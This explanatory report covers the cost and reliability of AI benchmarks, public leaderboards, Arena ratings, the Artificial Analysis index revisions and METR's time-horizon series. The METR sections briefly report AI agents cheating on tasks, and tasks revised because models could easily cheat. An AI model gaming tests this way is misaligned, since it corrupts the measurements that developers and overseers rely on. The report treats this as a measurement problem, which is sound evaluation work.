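To raise the ranking's reliability to 0.9, a tester needs about 21 tasks if *ρ* is 0.30 but about 290 if it is 0.03. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so a tester can't drop many of them at random without making the ranking less reliable.

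Scaffolds also make this harder, because a set of tasks that represents the full benchmark well for one scaffold may not do so for another. When Ndzomga used results from some scaffolds to choose tasks, then tested those tasks on agents with a different scaffold, the ranking stayed fairly accurate. With the best selection method for each benchmark, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. But the predicted full scores got much worse, explaining 65% of the differences between agents, compared with 90% when the tester already had results from all the scaffolds.

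That is a serious drawback for measuring progress. Rankings are enough to choose an agent, but measuring a trend also requires the distances between scores. If each new model beats the last, the ranking looks the same whether the gains are 2 points or 20.

Even the agreement between rankings is partly automatic, because the selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, the rule kept 95 of 300 tasks. If results on different tasks were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the score on those 95 would still have a correlation of √(95/300), or 0.56, with the full score. Krumdick and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting results on questions they did not use for the estimate.

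A large jump in capability can make the selected tasks obsolete. If half of the earlier agents solved a task and 95% of the new ones do, an attempt at it provides less than a fifth as much information as before. The tester then has to run the full benchmark again and choose new tasks. This is most likely when progress speeds up, which is also when frequent testing matters most, so the savings are least dependable in those periods.

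There is no general way so far to cut the cost of benchmarks in which the agent trains models. OpenAI offers a version of PaperBench that checks the agent's code without running it. It costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but this version doesn't test whether the agent can reproduce the papers' results.

### Sharing results

Different groups often pay for the same test. Ghosh and colleagues describe how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist might each run the same model on the same benchmark because the earlier testers published only a final score. If two groups share every result, each pays half as much per result. This saves slightly less than Ndzomga's rule typically does, but sharing loses no accuracy, and the two methods can be combined.

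*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format and a public database for this purpose. Three of its authors also worked on the article by Ghosh and colleagues, which recommends it. Each record shows who ran a test, which model and settings they used, and how they calculated the score. It can also include the model's answer to every question. Software automatically converts results from popular testing programs and leaderboards to the common format.

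By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without repeats and excluding the high cost of agents. Yet the results cover less than 0.5% of the roughly 50 million possible model-benchmark pairs. The model count is too high because some models appear under several names. For example, the list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", each with about 600 results.

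Missing settings are a bigger problem. For more than 98% of the results, the database doesn't show which company or service ran the model. Testing details can change scores a lot. The same model has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the tests used different software, and an analyst who found only one of the scores couldn't know how far off it might be. A common format makes it easier to see which details are missing, but it can't recover details the original tester never recorded.

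Sharing also can't provide the first result for a new model, so it saves less on keeping a trend up to date than on reconstructing the past. Its greatest benefit for future testing may come from publishing results for individual questions or tasks, which would let others work out which questions to keep without paying for the full benchmark first. All the methods for choosing questions need these results, but Ndzomga notes that most benchmarks publish only total scores.

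### Many shallow tests or a few deep ones

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between testing many models briefly and a few thoroughly. For estimating a trend, the best number of tasks per model depends mainly on what it costs to get started with each one. Let *f* be the fixed cost of adding a model, such as setup and checking, and *c* the cost of one task. Let *a* be the typical distance of a model's true score from the trend, and *b* the typical random variation in a single task. If these errors are independent, the most efficient number of tasks per model is

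*k* = (*b*/*a*) × √(*f*/*c*)

With *a* = 3 points, *b* = 45 points and a fixed cost of $200, this gives about 2,100 tasks if each costs 1 cent, 212 if each costs $1 and 67 if each costs $10. So when tasks are expensive, it is better, up to a point, to run shorter tests on more models.

| Tasks per model, at $1 each | Models that $40,000 covers | Error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 182 | 0.8 points |
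| 212 | 97 | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.6 points |

There may not be 97 frontier models to test in a year. If there are fewer, the leftover money is probably better spent on other benchmarks than on more questions from the same one. Krumdick and colleagues found that spreading a fixed number of questions over more tasks generally improved predictions for unseen tasks.

The best argument for deep tests is that they give early warning. Cottier points out in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that reasoning models often do better when testers spend more on running them, and that the same performance soon becomes much cheaper. An expensive test today can therefore show what many people will be able to afford in a year or two. If the cost of a fixed score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a result that costs $10,000 now will cost $100 to $400 in two years. A tester who tries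 only cheap settings could miss a capability until it is widespread. Cottier thinks that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

Many short questions also can't replace one long task, because an agent may answer every question about a research method correctly and still fail to carry out a project that takes days. Only repeated, in-depth tests can show how often it succeeds at such work. They also leave staff time to read the records and notice cheating or faulty software.

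Ndzomga recommends short tests for routine updates and full tests at the start, for occasional checks, and after large jumps in capability. The short tests also help the tester decide when to run a full one. If a new model suddenly solves most of the tasks selected for the short test, the selection is out of date and the model deserves a closer look.

At HAL's average cost, $200,000 a year would pay for one run of the full suite on each of 45 models. If Ndzomga's rule cut the cost by 63%, the same budget would cover short tests of 40 models and full tests with eight repeats for three of them. But if all 40 were frontier models and the cost of testing them tripled within a year, the low end of the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, the short tests alone would then use up almost the entire budget.

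## How public leaderboards cover the field

Most people who follow AI progress rely on a handful of public leaderboards and testing programs rather than running tests themselves. These differ in who funds them, which models they include, and what they do when a test becomes too easy. Almost all can show roughly which models lead today, but far fewer can show how fast models have improved, because that requires comparable scores for models released years apart.

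### Who runs them and what they include

Epoch AI opened its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself, such as GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, and collects outside results for others, especially those it could not afford to run. Philanthropic grants and donations fund most of this work, though some projects have dedicated grants or are commissioned.

Artificial Analysis and Arena are companies. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it makes money by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI labs, so some of its customers have models on its leaderboard. In 2026 Arena announced sales at an annual rate of $100 million, more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes in total. The text leaderboard alone had 339 models and about 5.8 million votes on 11 April, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026).

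The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit whose donors include AI labs. It publishes the names of all its donors and says they have no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab take no part in decisions about that lab's results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models mainly for risks to national security and public safety. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from more than 30 models.

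| | Funding | Models | When new models appear | Older models | Settings | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hub | Mostly grants and donations | 179 in a related 2025 dataset | Often on release day | Tested along with new ones | Fixed for its own runs | Scores, and full records for most of its own runs |
| Artificial Analysis | Company | 734 (November 2026) | Sometimes on release day | Mostly not rescored for version 5 | Fixed, with a few exceptions | Scores on each benchmark, some sample questions |
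| Arena (text) | Sale of evaluations | 339 (April 2026) | After at least 1,000 votes | Collect votes until retired | Visitors write the prompts | Some of the votes, and the rating software |
| ARC Prize | Donations, some from AI labs | A selection | Within 30 days, if tested | May be taken off the list | Fixed, with two setups for ARC-AGI-3 | Model outputs and recordings of games |
| UK AISI | Government | Over 30 (December 2025) | In occasional reports | Go back to 2022 | Usually ten repeats per task | Combined results only |

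The model counts aren't directly comparable. The figure for Epoch AI's hub, for example, comes from the dataset that Ho and colleagues assembled for their own study. A high count also doesn't guarantee good coverage of the frontier. Epoch AI prioritizes major releases from the main labs, then looks for strong open-weight models, models from outside the United States, and models whose training compute it can estimate. This order is sensible for studying trends because it covers the frontier first and then the models that help explain it.

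ARC Prize is more selective. To be included, a company that offers its model through a commercial API must earn more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that such a company has to make its models useful to many customers, so it is less likely to build one just to do well on ARC-AGI. The rule probably reduces that risk, but it could also exclude an unknown startup with an unusually good model from the official series.

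### How soon a new model appears

The changelog of Arena, formerly LMArena, lists the date each model joined a leaderboard. Five leading models of 2026 took between one day and three weeks to appear on the text leaderboard.

| Model | Release | Text leaderboard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 10 June | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 31 July | 22 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 27 July | 3 days |
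| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 2 September | 1 day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 11 September | 9 days |

GPT-5.6 Sol was on one of Arena's coding leaderboards a day after release, so its long wait applied only to some kinds of work. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's rating before enough people have voted. AutoEval uses another model that Arena trained on millions of past votes to predict which answers people will prefer. This should work well for models that resemble earlier ones, but a model that is good in some new way is harder to rate because nobody has voted on anything similar yet.

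A missing score matters more than a short delay. ARC Prize's 30-day limit applies only to evaluations it has decided to run, so the limit didn't guarantee Fable 5 a score on ARC-AGI-3.

### From votes to ratings

Arena has no answer key. It turns visitors' votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. Each model *i* has a rating *R*ᵢ, and the probability that it beats model *j* depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

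P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a 400-point lead to 91%. The software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. With those ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

The method can compare two models even if voters never compared them directly. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result implies a gap of about 70 points, so A should be about 140 points ahead of C and win about 69% of the votes between them. A model from 2026 can be compared this way with one that Arena retired in 2024, as long as a chain of direct comparisons connects them, though each link adds some error.

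LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the public version of the rating software, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055 to 1067 |

The 63-point gap between the two Gemini models means that people would prefer the stronger one about 59% of the time. Grok 4 has a wider interval because it had fewer votes. For a model that faces opponents of similar strength whose ratings are already known precisely, the standard error of the rating is about 347/√*n* after *n* votes. The intervals in the table would then correspond to roughly 11,000 votes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2,100 for Grok 4. At 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, the 95% interval is about 22 points in each direction, which is often wider than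 the gap between neighboring models.

Arena also has to correct for how it collects votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that new and leading models appear more often than others, and that Arena weights votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into comparisons. It found that people in these chats favored the answer on the left, and favored models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to its rating formula for each bias. For example, if left-hand answers win 52% of votes between equally good models, the new term accounts for the extra 2 percentage points, so models on the left get no credit for them.

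### What Arena ratings show about progress

Arena can saturate even though its ratings have no maximum, because votes can stop distinguishing models. Suppose a new model gives a visibly better answer than its predecessor on 20% of prompts, and people choose at random on the rest. It wins 60% of the votes and gains 70 points. The next model is a similar improvement, but the prompts have become so easy for both models that people notice a difference on only 10%. It wins 55% and gains 35 points. Progress appears to have halved because fewer of the visitors' prompts need a better model.

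A model may gain points on Arena without having changed if the prompts shift toward work it does well. The votes that Arena added in May come from conversations already under way, which have longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena also planned to add votes from March to May retroactively, which would shift some published ratings from those months.

Only the differences between ratings have meaning, since adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions the same. It is therefore a mistake to build a trend from old screenshots of the leaderboard, which may have different zero points. An analyst should take all the ratings from a single calculation, so that at least the method and the zero point are the same for every model. Even then, the ratings of retired models depend on what people asked while those models were available, and some ratings benefit from the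 private testing that Singh and colleagues documented.

Arena's text ratings are good evidence of which current models people like best, and anyone can check their margin of error. Whether progress is speeding up is harder to judge from the ratings, which are only weak evidence of it. A change in how fast they rise could come from the models, the prompts or the visitors, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

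### What version 5 did to the Artificial Analysis index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. This makes it easy to understand and update, but the average changes whenever the benchmarks do. As a result, when the blogger datamager tried to find out in August 2026 how much the best model had improved, the top score had fallen from 69 to 61 in a year.

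| Date | Index version | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2.2 | 69 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | 51 |
| August 2026 | 4.1 | 61 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | 58 |
| November 2026 | 5.0 | 65 |

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 51 points in January. Plotting these numbers as a single line would make the best models appear to have become slightly worse in 15 months.

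The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions that began in 2026, four of them in September. Some made only small fixes, but by October none of the ten benchmarks in January's version 4.0 remained in its original form in version 5. Benchmarks carried over unchanged from the previous version make up only 35% of the weight in version 5. Revised benchmarks make up another 35%, and the other 30% is for two new ones, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 scientific research tasks.

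The new benchmarks also explain most of the jump in the best proprietary model's lead over the best open-weight model, from 3 points to 12. On an index of this kind, the gap between two models is

gap = Σ *w*ₖ (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)

where *w*ₖ is the weight of benchmark *k*, and *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the two models' scores on it. The scores that Artificial Analysis published with version 5 show where most of the 12 points come from. The leader was Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, and the best model in the open-weight group was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46.

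| Benchmark | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (revised) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2 (revised) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| The other five | 50% | – | – | 1 point or less |

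The two new benchmarks account for more than half of the gap, and the two revised ones for most of the rest. On the other half of the index, the models score nearly the same, and Kimi K3.1 Pro even had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. So the jump from 3 points to 12 shows that the best proprietary models have a much larger advantage in research and hard academic questions than in the tasks that made up the earlier index. It isn't evidence that open models fell behind in October.

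The size of the gap also depends on what counts as an open-weight model. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights when Artificial Analysis published the results. The best model that people could download scored 32, which is 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, a small proprietary model.

AISI has better evidence of change in one field, cybersecurity. In 2026 it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Open models were catching up by this measure, but the result may not hold for the scientific work on which Kimi did so badly.

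### Why old scores don't carry over

Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI, used the Intelligence Index for its main chart of the race between labs until November 2026. Globaia's *The Acceleration* explains that version 5 of the index rescored only the newest models, so the index could no longer show the race since 2023. The dashboard now uses Epoch AI's capability index, which is meant to keep old and new models on one scale.

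With repeats, the nine benchmarks in version 5 take 6,252 attempts for each model at one effort setting, so rescoring all 734 models would have taken about 4.6 million. One frontier model for each half-year since early 2023 would be enough to show a trend, which means about eight models and 50,000 attempts. Some of those models are no longer available, and the oldest would probably score close to zero on most of the new tests. Even so, rerunning a few well-chosen models from 2025 and early 2026 would have shown the size of the break much more clearly than the new scores alone.

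Artificial Analysis updates old results when it can do so cheaply. In November it adopted a better grading method for CritPt v2 and regraded every model's existing answers. Regrading costs far less than running the models again, but it works only if the questions stay the same.

One test in the index, AA-Briefcase, consists of long office projects and rates models by comparing them with each other, much as Arena does. A model's rating could change whenever a new competitor joins, so Artificial Analysis freezes it when adding the model to the index and converts it to a score with the formula (rating − 500)/2000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads this test with a rating of 1812, which converts to 66%. Freezing keeps scores steady within a version of the index, but any error in the first measurement also remains.

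In October, Artificial Analysis removed two benchmarks that models had not yet saturated, SciCode and AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. In August, datamager had projected that SciCode would stay useful beyond 2028 and AA-LCR until early 2027. Artificial Analysis wanted more private tests and more realistic work, which are good reasons if the aim is to help people choose a model. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about creating meaningful tests at the frontier. A tester who finds a better benchmark therefore has reason to use it at once.

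Intelligence Index scores can be compared over time only within the same version. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 in November can be compared with Opus 5.5's 58 in October, but not with the 69 that led the index in 2025. On its *AI Trends* page, Artificial Analysis now uses the Intelligence Index to rank the leading models of each lab and country, but it bases most of its charts of capability over time on a separate Progress Index, launched along with version 5.

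### Fixed versions and rolling questions

ARC Prize scores its benchmarks separately instead of combining them into one index, so adding a new one doesn't change the scores on the old ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in early 2025 with 120 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models. All models get the same tasks and answer directly, without tools.

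This gives a clean series until models saturate the benchmark. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. With 120 tasks and a single run, the standard error is about 4 points for the first score and about 2 for the second, so the 55-point rise is too large to be chance. But the benchmark went from moderately hard to nearly saturated in a little over seven months.

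ARC Prize plans a new version of its benchmark about once a year, partly because old tasks may leak. Each version can therefore show rapid change over several months, but not whether progress was faster in 2026 than in 2024. The foundation also says it may remove older models from its leaderboard. This is less of a problem for analysts than for casual readers, because it has published the detailed results for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 separately.

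LiveBench's main attraction is that it protects against contamination by gradually replacing its questions and drawing them from recent sources, such as mathematics competitions and research papers. White, Dooley and colleagues launched it in 2024 with support from the company Abacus.AI. They use only questions with answers that a program can check, and they publish questions and model answers so outsiders can see how a model got its score.

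Replacing a benchmark's questions gradually avoids a single large break in scores, but it can create a slow drift that is harder to notice. If testers replace a sixth of the questions every month, and each new batch is 6 points harder than the one it replaces, a model that never changes would lose 1 point a month. If the best models improved by 14 points a year, a chart of their scores at launch would show a gain of only 2. To avoid this, testers have to rerun older models on the current questions and compare only scores from the same set.

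### The British government's series

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks change over time, and its charts show the best result so far on each kind of task. It states that it does not aim to compare particular models or developers, so readers can't use it to find the best model, as they could with a typical leaderboard.

AISI's series is longer than most. The institute began testing in November 2023, but the report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025, so it must have gone back to test some older ones. In late 2023, the best models had a success rate below 5% on software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025, the rate was above 40%.

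AISI also chose tests that stayed informative. On its private biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. The best models scored about 40% below that level in 2022 and about 60% above it in 2025, or roughly 23% and 61%. Both scores are well away from 0% and 100%, and keeping the questions private makes contamination less likely.

However, outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the report gives combined results and AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it mainly shared its findings within government and with AI companies for the first two years. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the first public overview to 18 December 2025.

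In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either estimate predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a new, faster trend.

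A good testing series should pick up this kind of change. Outside analysts with results for each model and task could check how much of the revision came from new models and how much from starting the second estimate in late 2024. AISI could publish scores for individual models without revealing the tasks, which would make its series far more useful to others.

### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

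The largest public effort to test AI models, the Open LLM Leaderboard, has closed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started it in 2023 to test models that anyone could download. According to the company's *OpenEvals* page, which lists the leaderboard as an archived project, it tested more than 11,000 models.

The first set of benchmarks lasted about a year. By June 2024 scores had leveled off, and Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained what had gone wrong. Some developers had trained their models on data that included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so scores on these tests no longer reflected general ability. Other researchers had found mistakes in MMLU. GSM8K's scoring was also faulty because it treated a colon as the end of an answer, which cut off models that tended to explain their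 work.

Hugging Face replaced all the benchmarks on its leaderboard with six others, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. No test carried over unchanged, so the break was more complete than in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. The data files have about 7,300 entries for the first version and 4,600 for the second, and only models tested on both can connect the two sets of scores.

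In March 2025 a post on Hugging Face by burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended others, starting with Chatbot Arena. The post doesn't give reasons, but the leaderboard's history suggests that its tests had become outdated again. The second set consisted of public questions that models answered directly, at a time when developers were turning to reasoning models and agents. Hugging Face would have needed a third set of benchmarks, probably much more expensive, and would have had to run it on thousands of models. Specialized leaderboards run by other groups could do parts of this with less work.

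Hugging Face has kept the first version's results online in its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, and many of the models can still be downloaded. Researchers could run some of them on current benchmarks to extend the record of open models back to 2023. The archive never included proprietary models such as GPT-4, so researchers couldn't use it to measure how far the open models trailed the frontier.

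## METR's time horizons, a trend drawn from few models

METR's time-horizon series has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses of a large leaderboard. It puts models from GPT-2 in 2019 to the leading models of 2026 on one scale, but includes only a few dozen. It is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit it with helping to start the push for slower AI development.

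### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in a METR paper. The task set that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, and each task typically gets about four attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

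These professionals have never worked on the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

METR then runs a model on the same tasks with a scaffold, usually six times per task, and software grades each run as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success on a task of length *t*:

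*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

At *t* = *h* the probability is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The number *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 0.6 should succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), or 24 minutes for this model.

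A time horizon of four hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a four-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

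Repeated runs are therefore less useful than they seem. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, running each task six times instead of once would reduce the random error in its average success rate by only 15%. Running six times as many tasks once each would reduce it by 59%. Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs tend to agree. Across 26 models, all runs of a model on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's kind of curve, which treats the runs as independent, predicts about 60%.

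### Which models get a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that testing a model typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and try out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. For an open-weight model, they also have to find a host that runs it correctly and doesn't keep the private tasks. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but the software often breaks and staff have to restart some of them. They then look for runs in which the model cheated, first with automatic searches and then by hand.

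The delay varies a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both came out in November 2025. METR added a horizon for Opus 4.5 within a month, but didn't add one for Gemini 3 Pro until February 2026. Some models never get a horizon. METR asks readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and prioritizes tests that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

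On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizons page, which then listed three recent models without a horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the page's last logged update was still 8 May as of 6 October. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. If the frontier's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown about 2.6-fold over those five months.

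METR still tested models during this time, but not all of its tests could extend the chart. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

The series has especially few models near the frontier. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version from January 2026, has data on 24,008 runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found 20 models in these data with repeated runs on at least 60 tasks, and only ten of them had a horizon of 100 minutes or more. The older version of the data had five such models. The two versions share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests of the same trend.

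The gaps left by limited staff time mostly don't depend on how well a model would have scored, so they shouldn't bias the slope much. But METR also leaves out models with measured horizons above 16 hours when fitting the trend, because it considers such measurements unreliable with its January tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the same. Suppose several models have a true horizon of 16 hours, and the 95% intervals for their measured horizons extend a factor of 2 in each direction. About half would measure above 16 hours and be excluded. The rest would average about 12 hours, so the trend would be too low at its most recent end.

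### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the original set of 170 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The earliest point in the revised trend, OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023, is there only because METR ran the new tasks on it before OpenAI withdrew it.

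| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, with old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The numbers in parentheses are confidence intervals. At a doubling time of 165 days, the horizon grows 4.6-fold a year, and at 131 days it grows 6.9-fold. For models since 2024, the revision raised estimated annual growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold.

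Much of the apparent speed-up since 2023 comes from a lower estimate for GPT-4. Its estimated horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between these two models, the horizon doubled 5.7 times in the old data and 6.5 times in the new. The change for GPT-4 accounts for about four-fifths of the difference. Estimates for some models in between also changed a lot, such as GPT-5's, which rose from 138 minutes to 214.

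METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval, but METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely different set of tasks. Most of the tasks stayed the same, so the two estimates should have been closer than the interval suggests.

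METR switched its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to AISI's Inspect. To measure the effect of the switch, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. The table gives their horizons in minutes, along with results on the new tasks.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | 5 (3–10) |
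| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | 57 (30–101) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | 119 (73–201) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | 320 (170–729) |

Changing the software lowered o3's horizon by 17% and raised Sonnet 4.5's by 34%, so the effect had no consistent direction. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them better. METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new tasks with both systems, and each model's horizon differed by at most 3 minutes between the two. Switching to the new tasks changed o3's horizon more than switching to the new software did.

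On 3 March, METR made another change, correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every model's fitted success rate fall too slowly with task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 and 320 minutes in earlier versions of the data, and about 294 in the version that Metavert read in October. An analyst should therefore take all horizons from the same version, as with Arena's ratings.

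### Measuring horizons of more than a day

Even the enlarged task set was soon too easy. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would fall to 50%.

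Opus 4.6's time horizon depends heavily on a few tasks. Without the public tasks, it drops from 12 hours to about 7, largely because the model did very well on four public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate.

Failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a model's estimated time horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happens because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve, as if success depended only weakly on task length, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

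Longer tasks would solve much of this problem, but they are expensive to time. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks must double as quickly, and so will the cost of timing a fixed number of them.

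METR published results on new, harder tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. The estimated doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), or 10-fold growth a year. This is between METR's January estimates of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024, so the new figure alone isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

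The fast pace seems to have lasted. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the LessWrong forum about the January revision, also put growth at about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate doesn't show that slowdown yet.

The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and the 27 hours in November don't make a reliable trend. Connecting them gives a 2.25-fold increase in about nine months, or a doubling time of almost eight months. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to nearly 70 hours by November. The new tasks may be harder for models than old tasks of the same length, or the figure for Opus 4.6 may have been too high. Its interval is wide enough to allow for much of the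 difference.

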